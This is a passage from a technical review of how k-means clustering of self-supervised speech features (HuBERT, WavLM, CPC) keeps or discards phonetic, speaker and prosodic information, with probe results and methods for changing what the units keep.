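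Speaker information declines in the later layers too, though a test with few speakers may not show this. With only 20 speakers, HuBERT's last layer identified them almost as accurately as its best layer. On a corpus of 98 speakers, *Where Does Timbre Hide?* reports that WavLM's accuracy fell from about 97% in layers 0 to 4 to about 76% in layers 9 to 12, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. Chiu and colleagues also found that speaker accuracy rises again in the last layers of some of the larger models, so taking features from near the top does not reliably hide the speaker.

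### How clustering shapes the model itself

HuBERT learns to predict cluster labels, so k-means affects the features before anyone extracts units from them. Huo and Dunbar (2025) measured this effect in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*. wav2vec 2.0 has almost the same architecture, but it learns its labels during a single round of training and learns to distinguish the right label from decoys. Either difference could explain why its last layers represent phones and words less well than HuBERT's.

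Huo and Dunbar trained HuBERT with its usual objective and with the decoys, for two rounds each. They then measured how closely the features in each layer correlate with phone, word and speaker labels. The objective made little difference. The round made a large one:

- After the first round, the correlation with phones dropped sharply beyond layer 9, and the correlation with speakers was highest in the last layers.
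- After the second round, the correlation with phones stayed high to the end, and the correlation with speakers fell in the last layers.
- A third round, with the usual objective only, raised the correlation with words and lowered the one with speakers again.

A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many updates as two HuBERT rounds combined still resembled the first-round models, so longer training doesn't explain the change. Tanibata and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing the two rounds after 250,000 updates each. The best layer for phones was layer 5 in the first round and layer 9 in the second.

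Huo and Dunbar suggest that in each round the model learns abstractions useful for predicting its labels, and that clustering those abstractions produces more abstract labels for the next round. They also point out that the MFCCs behind the first labels already de-emphasise the speaker's voice, and that every training example contains a single speaker, so the model never compares two voices directly. If they are right, some of the speaker information that the model seems to remove is actually removed by earlier rounds of clustering.

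### When k-means would separate phones from speakers

The argument for separation uses the same arithmetic as the example of vowels and tones above. Suppose each frame has two coordinates, x and y. The phone determines x, which is −5 for [f] and 5 for [s], and the speaker determines y, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. All four combinations are equally common.

| Clustering | Mean squared error | The unit identifies | The residual identifies |
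|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2, split by phone | 1 | Phone | Speaker |
| K = 2, split by speaker | 25 | Speaker | Phone |
| K = 4 | 0 | Both | Neither |

With two clusters, k-means splits the data by phone. The centroids are (−5, 0) and (5, 0), and the residuals are (0, −1) and (0, 1) for both phones, so the units contain no speaker information and the residuals no phone information. With four clusters, each combination of phone and speaker has its own centroid, so the units also encode the speaker. Even in this example, designed to separate phone from speaker, the separation works only if K is small enough.

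Real features resemble the example in one respect. They vary more between phones than between speakers. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) averaged a CPC model's features for each combination of 40 speakers and 39 phones. Of the 13 directions along which these averages varied most, ten matched only differences between phones, one matched only differences between speakers, and two matched both.

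*Exploring Disentangled Neural Speech Codecs from Self-Supervised Representations* (2025) builds on this idea directly, using k-means centroids from WavLM to represent the content of speech. It describes the centroids as "commonly assumed to capture speaker-independent phonetic information". It represents the speaker by the residual's mean and standard deviation over the recording, and also uses the residual for prosody.

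### What the residual contains

Yeh and Tang tested the assumption on HuBERT Base. They fitted 1,024 clusters to layer 4 and to layer 9, and trained the same probes on the continuous features, the centroids and the residuals. The probe for phones and F0 was a network with three hidden layers, trained on newspaper text read aloud. The speaker probe was a version of ECAPA-TDNN, trained on VoxCeleb1, that received up to 12 seconds of speech at a time.

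| Input | Phone error (%) | F0 error (Hz) | Speaker EER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, continuous | 11.6 | 35.7 | 4.4 |
| Layer 4, units | 29.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| Layer 4, residual | 13.2 | 37.8 | 5.5 |
| Layer 9, continuous | 7.3 | 41.0 | 6.5 |
| Layer 9, units | 23.4 | 72.9 | 21.5 |
| Layer 9, residual | 8.3 | 41.7 | 7.3 |

Most of the loss of speaker and pitch information occurs at the quantiser. Going from layer 4 to layer 9 raises the speaker EER by 2.1 points and the F0 error by 5.3 Hz, while quantising layer 9 raises them by 15.0 points and 31.9 Hz. The speaker is easier to recognise from the layer 9 features than from a log-mel spectrogram (EER 13.2%, F0 error 38.4 Hz), and pitch is only slightly harder to recover. The model has therefore removed little that these probes can detect.

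The residual that k-means discards has a phone error of 8.3%, so it identifies phones almost as well as the full features and much better than the units do. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that k-means separates phones from speakers. If it did, the units from layer 9 would have a phone error near 7.3% and an EER near 50%, while the residual would have a phone error close to that of guessing and an EER near 6.5%. Only the prediction for the residual's EER is correct.

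That result rules out a clean division into a phonetic part and a speaker part. It doesn't by itself show that the units have lost phonetic information, because the residual might only duplicate what the units contain. The evidence of a loss is the gap between the units (23.4%) and the continuous features (7.3%).

### Why both parts can identify the phone

Some of the phonetic information in the residual comes from mixed clusters. If unit 40 covers some frames of [f] and some of [s], the [f] frames will tend to lie on one side of the centroid and the [s] frames on the other, so the direction of the residual helps distinguish them.

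But even when each cluster contains only one phone, the residual can still identify that phone. If, in the example, the speaker shifts [f] along y as before but shifts [s] along a third coordinate, z, the units with K = 2 still identify the phone perfectly. The residuals are now (0, ±1, 0) for [f] and (0, 0, ±1) for [s], so the nonzero coordinate also identifies the phone. Real voices probably behave a little like this, because a longer vocal tract changes an [s] differently from a vowel.

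A linear probe couldn't use that pattern, since the residuals of both phones average to zero, but a network with hidden layers could. This may help explain why Yeh and Tang's results appear to conflict with Huo and Dunbar's 2026 study of words, in which subtracting phone averages removed most of what a linear probe could detect about the phone. Yeh and Tang subtracted k-means centroids and used a stronger probe, and its error hardly rose. Running a linear probe on Yeh and Tang's residuals would show how much of the difference comes from the probe and how much from the mismatch between clusters and phones.

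A single frame also contains information about more than one phone. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, tested this with vector arithmetic. If the features represent voicing consistently, taking the vector for [b], subtracting [d] and adding [t] should give something close to [p]. This worked with the middle frame of a phone and, less often, for the phones just before and after it. Two phones away, the success rate was close to zero. In WavLM Large, the directions for the previous, current and next phone were roughly perpendicular.

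A frame in the vowel of "nine" therefore indicates both the vowel and the [n] on each side. A set of 1,024 units is too small to distinguish every such combination, so much of the context is likely to end up in the residual. Context also helps identify the current phone, because English allows only some sequences of sounds.

Phonetic information is also redundant within the features. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise 39 phones from HuBERT's layer 11, and it was right 87.8% of the time. They then deleted every direction that such a classifier used and trained a new one on what remained, which was still right 85.6% of the time. LEACE, a method that uses the covariance between features and labels to choose which directions to delete, reduced the accuracy to 29.6%. The phone information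 is thus spread widely enough for one set of directions to replace another, and removing nearly all of it takes a method designed to do so, which k-means is not.

### A lower bound on what the units contain

Probes for phones, pitch and speakers cover only three properties. Yeh and Tang also wanted to know how much of the whole sound a representation contains, which they call its completeness. They define it as the mutual information between the representation R and the log-mel spectrogram X:

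$$I(R;X) = H(X) - H(X\mid R)$$

Nobody can compute H(X | R) directly, because it depends on the true distribution p(x | r) of spectrograms for a given representation. But any approximate distribution q gives a limit. Start with

$$-H(X\mid R) = \mathbb{E}[\log p(x\mid r)] = \mathbb{E}[\log q(x\mid r)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x\mid r)}{q(x\mid r)}\right]$$

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side smaller, so

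$$I(R;X) \ge H(X) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(x\mid r)]$$

Now let a network f predict the spectrogram from the representation, and let q be a normal distribution centred on the prediction, with a variance of 1 in each of the d dimensions. Then

$$I(R;X) \ge H(X) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-f(r)\rVert^2 - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

H(X) is unknown, but it and the constant at the end are the same for every representation. Yeh and Tang print a different constant, but this doesn't affect comparisons. The smaller the network's squared error, the more information the representation is guaranteed to contain.

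| Representation | Bits per frame | Squared error, layer 4 | Squared error, layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous features | 24,576 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
| RVQ, eight codebooks | 80 | 63.8 | 75.1 |
| K-means units | 10 | 82.6 | 91.6 |

A complete representation does not necessarily make its information accessible to a probe. Layer 9 units, at 10 bits a frame, contain less of the sound than the log-mel spectrogram, which is complete by this definition. Yet the phone error was 23.4% with the units and 37.3% with the spectrogram.

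The bound can be loose. Layer 12 had a squared error of 52.8, slightly better than the 54.2 for layer 9, but HuBERT computes layer 12 from layer 9, so layer 12 can't contain more information about the recording. The probing network must have missed some of the information in layer 9. Yeh and Tang therefore treat their results as evidence of what is present, and warn that a gap between two scores doesn't prove that information was lost.

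The RVQ row shows the effect of keeping the residual. In layer 9, using eight codebooks instead of one lowered the phone error from 23.4% to 14.8% and the speaker EER from 21.5% to 12.8%, so the later codebooks restored both phonetic and speaker information. Osakuade and King's experiments show that clustering the residual also recovers some lexical tone.

The position of the centroids matters as well as their number. When Yeh and Tang adjusted the eight codebooks for layer 4 to predict the spectrogram better, still at 80 bits a frame, the phone error fell from 22.5% to 13.8% and the EER from 9.9% to 5.9%. Both are close to the scores of the continuous features. The F0 error fell less, from 60.7 to 49.8 Hz, and stayed well above the 35.7 Hz of the continuous features.

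### Separate directions do not make separate units

Several studies have found that self-supervised models represent phones and speakers along different directions. This does not necessarily mean that the discrete units separate them too.

Liu and colleagues averaged features by speaker and by phone, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which each set of averages varied. On a scale where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is parallel, each of the 20 leading speaker directions in the larger of their two CPC models had an average similarity of only 0.13 to the phone direction nearest to it. They then deleted the speaker directions from every frame. For a direction v of length 1, this means replacing a vector h with

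$$h' = h - (h^{\top}v)\,v$$

Deleting all 40 speaker directions raised a speaker probe's error from 0.45% to 82.3%, while the phone error rose only from 25.2% to 25.4%. ABX errors across speakers fell from 4.1% to 3.8%. Directions learned from other speakers worked less well, raising the speaker error to only 65.5%, compared with 97.5% for guessing.

Unrelated directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a low similarity between speaker and phone directions could be weak evidence that training separated them. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore included untrained networks. They deleted the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the largest, and measured how much of the variation between phone averages remained. In an untrained CPC network, the leading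 speaker and phone directions were strongly aligned, and deleting the speaker directions also removed much of the phone variation. In the trained CPC model, and in HuBERT, WavLM, wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec, most of the phone variation remained. The last layers of an untrained HuBERT also preserved it fairly well, so training isn't the only cause. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) applies the same measure to tones.

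These results show that the two kinds of information are separable, but k-means does not separate them. It measures distance across all directions at once, and each centroid has a position along the speaker directions as well as the phone directions. In the first toy example, x and y are exactly perpendicular, yet the four-unit codebook encodes both. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes the speaker's part of the features with a linear projection before running k-means.

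Naowarat and colleagues tested the limits of linear removal by estimating directions from 1,172 speakers, deleting progressively more of layer 11's 768 dimensions, and testing what remained on 40 new speakers. Speaker information was much harder to confine to a subset of dimensions than phone information.

| Dimensions deleted | Speaker accuracy (%) | Phone error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9 | 12.2 |
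| 40 | 39.7 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 23.8 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 3.7 | 36.6 |

Deleting 500 dimensions lowers a linear probe's speaker accuracy to nearly 2.7%, the score from always guessing the most common speaker, and adds 5 points to the phone error. In Yeh and Tang's test, quantising layer 9 added 16 points to the phone error. The tests use different layers, probes and recordings, but they suggest that clustering discards more phonetic information than is necessary to remove speaker information.

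In *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) split features from layer 6 of WavLM Large into a part that changes over time and a part that is fixed for each speaker. Pitch appeared in both. A speaker's average pitch was associated with the leading direction of the fixed part, as was sex. Changes of pitch within a sentence were associated with the changing part, but only in its twelfth direction, while loudness was prominent in the second.

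They confirmed this by altering one direction at a time and turning the features back into sound. Altering either direction changed the pitch, but they heard a change in the speaker's apparent sex only when they altered the speaker direction by a large amount. The directions in the changing part are ordered by how much of the variation each one explains, so K-means would tend to preserve the pattern of loudness before the melody.

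### How selective the loss is

For most users of discrete units, it may be enough for k-means to remove more information about the speaker than about the content, even if it doesn't separate the two cleanly. Whether it removes more about the speaker depends on how they measure the information lost.

At layer 9, quantisation multiplies the phone error by 3.2 and the speaker EER by 3.3, but the proportional loss in above-chance speaker performance is twice the loss in phone accuracy. Phone accuracy falls from 92.7% to 76.6%, so the units keep 83% of it. The speaker margin, which is how far the EER is below the 50% expected by chance, falls from 43.5 points to 28.5, so the units keep 66%. Correcting phone accuracy for guessing barely changes the share kept, since the most common phone makes up only about 8% of frames. At layer 4, the loss is larger for speakers on both measures. The phone error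 grows 2.6 times and the EER 4.3 times, and the units keep 79% of phone accuracy and 68% of the speaker margin.

Pitch can't be put on the same scale, because Yeh and Tang don't report the error from guessing. If half the speech came from men averaging 120 Hz and half from women averaging 210 Hz, and each voice varied by about 30 Hz, always guessing 165 Hz would give an error of about 54 Hz, lower than the 72.9 Hz for layer 9 units. Their pitch labels probably vary more than this, perhaps because of tracking errors, but the units may still provide very little pitch information in this test. Resynthesis suggests that the units keep at least the speaker's typical pitch.

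Phones and speakers also differ in how much speech the probe receives. The phone probe classifies single frames, while the speaker probe can combine several hundred. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Naowarat and colleagues' linear probe picked the right speaker out of 40 from one frame of continuous features 79.9% of the time. Fano's inequality converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information. If the speakers are equally common, one frame carries at least

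$$\log_2 40 - H(0.2) - 0.2\log_2 39 \approx 5.3 - 0.7 - 1.1 = 3.5 \text{ bits}$$

about the speaker, where H(0.2) is the entropy of an event with a 20% probability. One of Sicherman and Adi's 200 HuBERT units carries at most about 0.13 bits, by the estimate given earlier. Per frame, then, quantisation seems to remove more than 95% of the speaker information. The same 200 units resolve roughly 59% of the uncertainty about the phone, so they keep at least 59% of whatever the features contain about it. The two studies use different recordings, and Naowarat and colleagues may have trained and tested on frames from the same recordings, which would make the speaker easier to recognise. Even so, the gap is too large to put down to those differences alone.

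The claim that units separate content from speaker therefore holds for single frames but not for whole recordings, because the speaker stays the same throughout and small clues add up. Lost information about a phone can't be recovered in the same way, because the phone changes every few frames.

The advantage also shrinks as K grows, much as in the toy example. In De Seyssel, Lavechin and colleagues' probes of an English CPC model, 50 units kept 80% of the above-chance margin for phone class and 62% of the margin for the speaker's sex, while 200 units kept 84% and 81%.

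Resynthesis provides the best evidence that discrete units separate content from voice, since speech generated from k-means units kept the words and lost much of the voice. By contrast, Torres and colleagues found that continuous representations stayed close to the original audio even when their training favoured linguistic content. These included Soft Units, continuous vectors that a network learns by predicting discrete units. Training a model to represent content was therefore not enough to remove the voice. The researchers thought codebook size had only a secondary effect.

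The phonetic information in the residual matters most to people who use the residual to measure prosody. *Self-supervised Speech Comparison for L2 Phone, Rhythm, and Intonation Scoring* (2026) scores language learners' intonation this way. It subtracts the k-means centroid from each frame, subtracts the residual's average over the utterance, divides by its standard deviation, and uses the distance between two recordings as the score. Subtracting the average should remove most of what is constant about the voice, but it doesn't remove the phonetic information, so a learner with perfect intonation could still get a poor intonation score for mispronouncing a vowel.

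## Changing what the units keep

K-means discards some of the information in HuBERT's features, so developers can partly choose what the units keep. They can retrain the model before clustering, change how frames are assigned to clusters, or keep the same units and supply the missing information separately. Each option has a drawback, and often it worsens a property the developer wasn't trying to change.

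### Training the model to ignore the voice

HuBERT's training labels contain some speaker information, which gives the network a reason to represent the voice. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *ContentVec*, changed HuBERT's training in three ways to remove that reason:

1. They convert every training recording to one speaker's voice, run the result through HuBERT, and cluster the features from layer 7 into 100 groups. The network must therefore predict the labels that each recording would have had if that one person had spoken it.
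2. The network receives two altered copies of the original recording. In each copy, random factors between 1/1.4 and 1.4 shift F0 and the formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. A contrastive loss makes each frame's vector more similar to the same frame in the other copy than to other frames in the recording.
3. The layers that predict the labels also receive a speaker vector. Any speaker information left in the labels can then come from that vector instead of the features.

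The table gives error rates in per cent for 100 k-means units from each model. The last column shows how often a language model trained on the units fails to distinguish real words from invented ones.

| Model | ABX, same speaker | ABX, across speakers | Real or invented word |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 6.1 | 7.4 | 36.2 |
| HuBERT, one more round of training | 6.0 | 7.2 | 34.0 |
| ContentVec | 5.1 | 6.3 | 33.3 |

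The middle row controls for an additional round of training. ContentVec learns from the labels of a finished HuBERT, which would help even without removing speaker information. The additional round explains little of the improvement in ABX but about three quarters of the improvement on words.

ContentVec lowered speaker identification accuracy by as much as 36% compared with that control. It also made foreign accents harder to classify, so it may be a poor choice for keeping the Glaswegian speaker's [r]. Qian and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss of content. The largest loss in their results is in searching recordings for a spoken phrase, where ContentVec scored 0.059 and the control scored 0.089.

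### Removing the voice from syllable-sized units

Some newer tokenisers produce one unit per syllable, which gives a language model much shorter sequences. They average the features over many frames, which tends to preserve the speaker's voice, as with SD-HuBERT's utterance labels. *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* proposes SylReg to counter this retention of speaker information.

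SylReg starts from two copies of HuBERT Base, each cut to nine layers. The teacher copy receives the original recording, and the student copy receives a version with formants and pitch shifted so that a man sounds more like a woman or the reverse. SylReg averages the features over two-second chunks and trains the student to match the teacher's averages. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.

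After this training, frames in the same syllable have similar vectors, so an algorithm can find syllable boundaries. It then averages the frames within each syllable and clusters the averages. Altering the voice changed 16.6% of the syllable units from ordinary HuBERT features, 19.4% of those from SD-HuBERT and 9.9% of those from SylReg. Using SylReg's boundaries to train another model, data2vec 2.0, lowered the figure to 7.7%.

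These figures probably overstate SylReg's performance, because the test alters voices the same way training does. A speaker probe on real recordings would be a stricter test. The method of alteration also matters. With random shifts, which sometimes produced unnatural voices, 12.2% of SylReg's units changed.

The units lose some fine phonetic detail. A small language model trained on units from the data2vec version did better on grammar than a comparable model trained on other syllable units (64.3% compared with 62.9%), but worse at telling real words such as "brick" from invented ones such as "blick" (68.3% compared with 72.1%). Speech generated from the units had a word error rate of 5.5%, still a good result for about 77 bits a second, compared with 2.0% for the original recordings.

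### Making units robust to noise

Segment-level codebooks, residual k-means and RVQ, described earlier, change the clustering step to keep more information, whereas Gat, Kreuk and colleagues (2022) change it to keep less. In *Augmentation Invariant Discrete Representation for Generative Spoken Language Modeling*, they leave HuBERT frozen and replace k-means with a small three-layer network.

To train that network, they first convert a clean recording into ordinary k-means units and merge consecutive repeats. Then they distort the recording by changing its speed or pitch or by adding echo or noise, and train the new quantiser to output the original string from the distorted version. The loss function, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all the ways to align the output with the shorter target string, so they can use distortions that change the recording's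 length. Once trained, the new quantiser can supply the targets for another one.

The measure of robustness is the edit distance between the deduplicated units of the clean and distorted recordings, adjusted for length. The table gives it as a percentage for HuBERT.

| Distortion | K-means, K = 100 | New quantiser, K = 100 | K-means, K = 500 | New quantiser, K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed changed by up to 20% | 42.0 | 29.7 | 50.6 | 36.5 |
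| Pitch shifted by up to four semitones | 48.7 | 32.8 | 58.9 | 40.8 |
| Echo | 30.4 | 21.3 | 39.7 | 25.8 |
| Background noise | 31.4 | 25.1 | 36.5 | 27.5 |

The 48.7% figure for pitch is far higher than the 5.9% that Onda and colleagues measured when they raised one word's pitch by 15%. The shifts here are often larger, the strings are deduplicated, and the figure includes any changes caused by distortion from the pitch-shifting software, which Onda and colleagues' control ruled out. The improvement from k-means to the new quantiser is more reliable than either figure alone, since both quantisers received the same recordings.

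Gat and colleagues point out that a quantiser that gave every frame the same unit would have an edit distance of zero, so a low distance is good only if the units still encode the content. Theirs did, with the ABX error across speakers falling from 7.7% to 6.2% at 100 units. Training HuBERT along with the quantiser improved the edit distance further but made ABX worse, so they kept HuBERT frozen.

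The method treats F0 and duration as irrelevant to what the speaker said. The loss doesn't make the quantiser repeat a unit for the right number of frames, so the timing of its output may be unreliable. The effect on intonation, which the experiments didn't test, is less clear. A constant shift changes the overall pitch level but not the rises and falls, so the rise on "nine" might affect the new units as much as the old ones.

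### Keeping the uncertainty of assignment

If a frame in the [f] of "fin" lies near the border between two clusters, it may be assigned the wrong unit, and a vocoder may then produce "thin". *A Comparison of Discrete and Soft Speech Units for Improved Voice Conversion* (van Niekerk, Carbonneau and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue for "soft units", which retain the uncertainty about which cluster a frame belongs to.

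They took 100 k-means units from layer 7 of HuBERT and trained the model further to predict them. At each frame the model outputs a vector s_t, which defines a probability for every unit i:

$$p(d_t=i\mid s_t)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_t,e_i)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_t,e_k)/\tau)}$$

Here e_i is a trainable vector for unit i, sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the closest unit. The synthesiser receives the vector s_t instead of an integer.

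The system in the table converts English speech to the voice of the woman in LJSpeech. An equal error rate of 50% is ideal here because it means a verifier cannot distinguish the converted speech from her real recordings.

| Input to the synthesiser | Word error rate (%) | Equal error rate (%) | Naturalness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete units | 5.4 | 49.8 | 3.69 |
| Soft units | 2.6 | 45.6 | 4.15 |
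| Continuous features | 2.8 | 27.8 | – |
| Original recordings | 2.0 | – | 4.57 |

Soft units halve the word errors but keep slightly more of the source voice. Both effects were larger in languages the system was not trained on. The word error rate fell from 64.6% to 28.2% in French and from 24.7% to 12.9% in Afrikaans, but the equal error rate also fell, from 49.6% to 33.9% in French and from 37.6% to 28.2% in Afrikaans. van Niekerk and colleagues suspect that soft units keep more of the source accent.

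Even the English result may understate how much information soft units contain about the speaker's voice. The synthesiser was trained on only one voice, so it could hardly have reproduced the source speaker's. When Torres and colleagues used a generator trained on many speakers, the speech it produced from soft units stayed close to the original.

Soft units also lack the practical advantages of integers. They take as much space to store as other continuous vectors, and a language model can't treat them as pseudo-text.

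### Soft assignment only at inference

*Leveraging Soft Distributions of SSL-Derived Discrete Speech Tokens for Downstream Inference* keeps most of those advantages by training the later system on ordinary units and softening the assignment only when the system is in use. It doesn't retrain the speech model or the codebook. If D_k is the squared distance from a frame's vector to centroid k, the weight of unit k is

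$$p_k=\frac{\exp(-D_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-D_j/\tau)}$$

A recogniser or vocoder normally looks up one trained vector E_k for each unit. Here it receives a weighted average of all the units' vectors, Σ p_k E_k.

Suppose a frame of "fin" has a squared distance of 40 to a [th] centroid and 44 to an [f] centroid, and every other centroid is far away. Ordinary assignment treats the frame as [th]. With τ = 8, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so the recogniser also receives evidence for [f]. As τ approaches zero, the method approaches ordinary assignment.

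The table gives word error rates in per cent for a recogniser trained on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with 1,024 units from WavLM Large.

| Test recordings | Ordinary units | Soft at inference | Continuous features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Lectures | 10.7 | 10.5 | 7.8 |
| Noisy speech | 20.4 | 18.8 | 16.0 |
| English read by Japanese speakers | 44.5 | 41.3 | 38.9 |

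The gains are small on speech similar to the training data and larger on noisy or non-native speech, which probably has more frames near cluster boundaries. With 4,096 units, soft assignment scored 38.8% on the Japanese speakers, matching continuous features.

Voice conversion also improved. With 1,024 units, the word error rate fell from 7.6% to 6.1%, and the output sounded slightly more like the target speaker, so there was no sign of the leak found with retrained soft units. But this test also used a vocoder trained on one voice, so the same caution applies.

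The user has to choose τ. The best value was 8 for most of the recordings and 13.5 for the Japanese speakers. The paper plots error rates for different values of τ on the test recordings, so its chosen settings may look slightly better than they would on new data. The method also needs the continuous features when it runs, so it can't improve an archive that contains only integers. It does not yet cover deduplicated units or spoken language models.

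### Adding pitch, duration and style

If the units lack prosody, the most direct remedy is to supply it separately. *Text-Free Prosody-Aware Generative Spoken Language Modeling* gives a language model three parallel streams. Mohamed and colleagues describe separate inputs and outputs for the units, their durations and a quantised pitch. The model therefore predicts each sound's duration and pitch along with the sound itself, and it continues a recording in a matching style.

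*Spirit LM* instead puts HuBERT units, pitch tokens and style tokens into one sequence. Each second of speech has up to 25 HuBERT units, 12.5 pitch tokens from a codebook of 64, and one style token from a codebook of 100. The program collapses repeated units and repeated pitch tokens, then sorts everything by time. Llama 2, a standard text model, can continue the resulting sequence without changes to its architecture.

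To test the result, the developers gave the model happy, sad or neutral speech and used a classifier to check whether its spoken continuation had the same sentiment. The sentiment matched 33% of the time with HuBERT units alone, no better than guessing, and 54% of the time with the added tokens. When the model continued the same kind of speech in writing, the added tokens raised the match rate only from 34% to 36%, so the model had learned to continue a tone of voice much better than to express it in words.

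The additional tokens reduced the language model's accuracy from 69.0% to 65.0% at telling real spoken words from invented ones, from 58.3% to 54.2% on grammar, and from 61.0% to 56.9% at choosing the right ending for a spoken story. The developers attribute this to the longer sequences. Parallel streams avoid the added length but require changes to the network.

Separate streams can also use many bits. The codec in *Exploring Disentangled Neural Speech Codecs from Self-Supervised Representations* uses 500 bits per second for its k-means units and 1,000 for the prosody it takes from the residual. It also stores a set of codes for the voice once per recording. When these codes used 1,280 bits, a speaker verifier comparing converted speech with the target speaker had an equal error rate of 5.6%, the same as with a continuous speaker vector. With 160 bits, the rate rose to 12.1%, so the converted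 speech matched the target speaker less closely.

### Removing the voice from prosody

An added pitch stream can bring back the speaker's identity, because average pitch helps identify a person. Everson and Ostendorf (2026), in *Privacy-preserving Prosody Representation Learning*, trained an encoder to represent prosody without the speaker's voice. Its input is an estimate of the sound the vocal folds produce before the vocal tract shapes it, with frequencies above 1 kHz filtered out to hide the words. It is trained like HuBERT, but its labels come from clusters of pitch, voicing and spectral slope.

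Two methods aim to remove speaker information. The first subtracts each speaker's average log F0 before making the labels. The second is adversarial training, in which a classifier learns to identify the speaker from the encoder's output while the encoder learns to make the classifier fail. The table shows speaker identification results on VoxCeleb1, along with F1 scores for detecting prominent syllables and phrase boundaries.

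| Encoder | Speaker identified (%) | Prominence | Phrase boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base, last layer | 64 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Prosody encoder | 41 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| With pitch normalised | 42 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| With adversarial training | 22 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| With both | 14 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Normalising the pitch alone didn't hide the speaker at all. Adversarial training alone did, but it damaged the prosody. Combining them removed more of the voice and did almost no damage to the prosody. A likely reason is that without normalisation, the labels require the encoder to represent how high the voice is, while the adversarial loss penalises it for doing so.

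An accuracy of 14% is still far above chance, since VoxCeleb1 has 1,251 speakers. Everson and Ostendorf caution that a recogniser with more speech from each person might do better. The prosody tests used seven professional radio announcers, all of whom were in the probes' training data. The encoder's output is continuous, so a system that needs prosody tokens would have to quantise it, and the results don't show what information would remain afterwards.

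### Retraining the units for words and prosody together

Onda and colleagues tried to encode prosody in a single stream of units without also encoding the speaker's voice. Their Phonological Tokenizer starts with 2,000 k-means units from layer 21 of WavLM Large and adjusts both the model and the centroids for two tasks at once.

Ordinary k-means makes this impossible because the choice of the nearest centroid has no useful gradient. Moving a vector slightly usually leaves its unit unchanged, or switches it abruptly at a border, and neither result shows which way to adjust the model. Differentiable k-means instead calculates gradients from a smooth function of the distances to the centroids, much like the soft assignment above. Training can then use transcript errors to adjust both the centroids and the speech model that produced the vectors.

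The two tasks are speech recognition and resynthesis, and their losses form a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recognition}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{resynthesis}}$$

The recognition loss favours units that identify the words, while the resynthesis loss favours units that preserve whatever the vocoder needs to rebuild the recording, including pitch and voice. But the vocoder also receives a speaker vector from a separate, frozen network, so the units need to carry less information about the voice.

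Training used VCTK, which has 44 hours of transcribed speech. It updated only the recogniser and the vocoder for the first 30 passes through the data, then updated the speech model and the centroids as well for the next 60.

Onda and colleagues chose α = 0.1 and then trained new classifiers and recognisers on the finished units. WavTokenizer, in the last row, is a neural codec with a single codebook.

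| Units | Word error rate, clean (%) | Word error rate, harder speech (%) | Emotion recognised (%) | Speaker identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, ordinary k-means | 4.3 | 7.1 | 41.7 | 27.7 |
| Recognition only (α = 0) | 4.0 | 7.0 | 41.7 | 20.6 |
| Phonological Tokenizer (α = 0.1) | 4.6 | 8.5 | 51.7 | 29.5 |
| Resynthesis only (α = 1) | 10.4 | 27.7 | 40.0 | 49.0 |
| WavTokenizer | 96.7 | 96.8 | 24.2 | 82.7 |

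Compared with ordinary units, the tokeniser improves emotion recognition by ten points, with slightly more word errors and almost no increase in speaker identification. Training for recognition alone (α = 0) removes some information about the speaker's voice, but adding a little resynthesis restores it, raising speaker identification from 20.6% to 29.5%.

With α = 1, the units contain much more of the voice, but emotion recognition is no better than with ordinary units. Of the weights tested, α = 0.3 gave the best emotion recognition. The researchers suggest that too much weight on resynthesis makes prosody hard to separate from timbre. This is plausible, because the emotion classifier was tested on unfamiliar speakers and would do badly if the same emotion produced different units for each voice.

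The emotion result is less certain than it looks. Every emotion score in the table is a multiple of 1/120, so the test set probably had 120 recordings. A ten-point gain would then correspond to 12 recordings, with a standard error of roughly 6 points.

Better evidence comes from voice conversion, where a vocoder trained on LJSpeech turned expressive speech from other speakers into the LJSpeech voice. The correlation between the F0 of the output and the source rose from 0.38 with ordinary units to 0.54 with a resynthesis weight of α = 0.1, while the word error rate rose only from 12.2% to 12.6%. Increasing α to 1 left the correlation at 0.54 but raised the word error rate to 26.8%.

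The method needs transcripts, so it loses one advantage of self-supervised units. The information preserved by the recognition loss may also depend on the language, since a Mandarin recogniser needs tone to distinguish words.

### An unexplained speaker result

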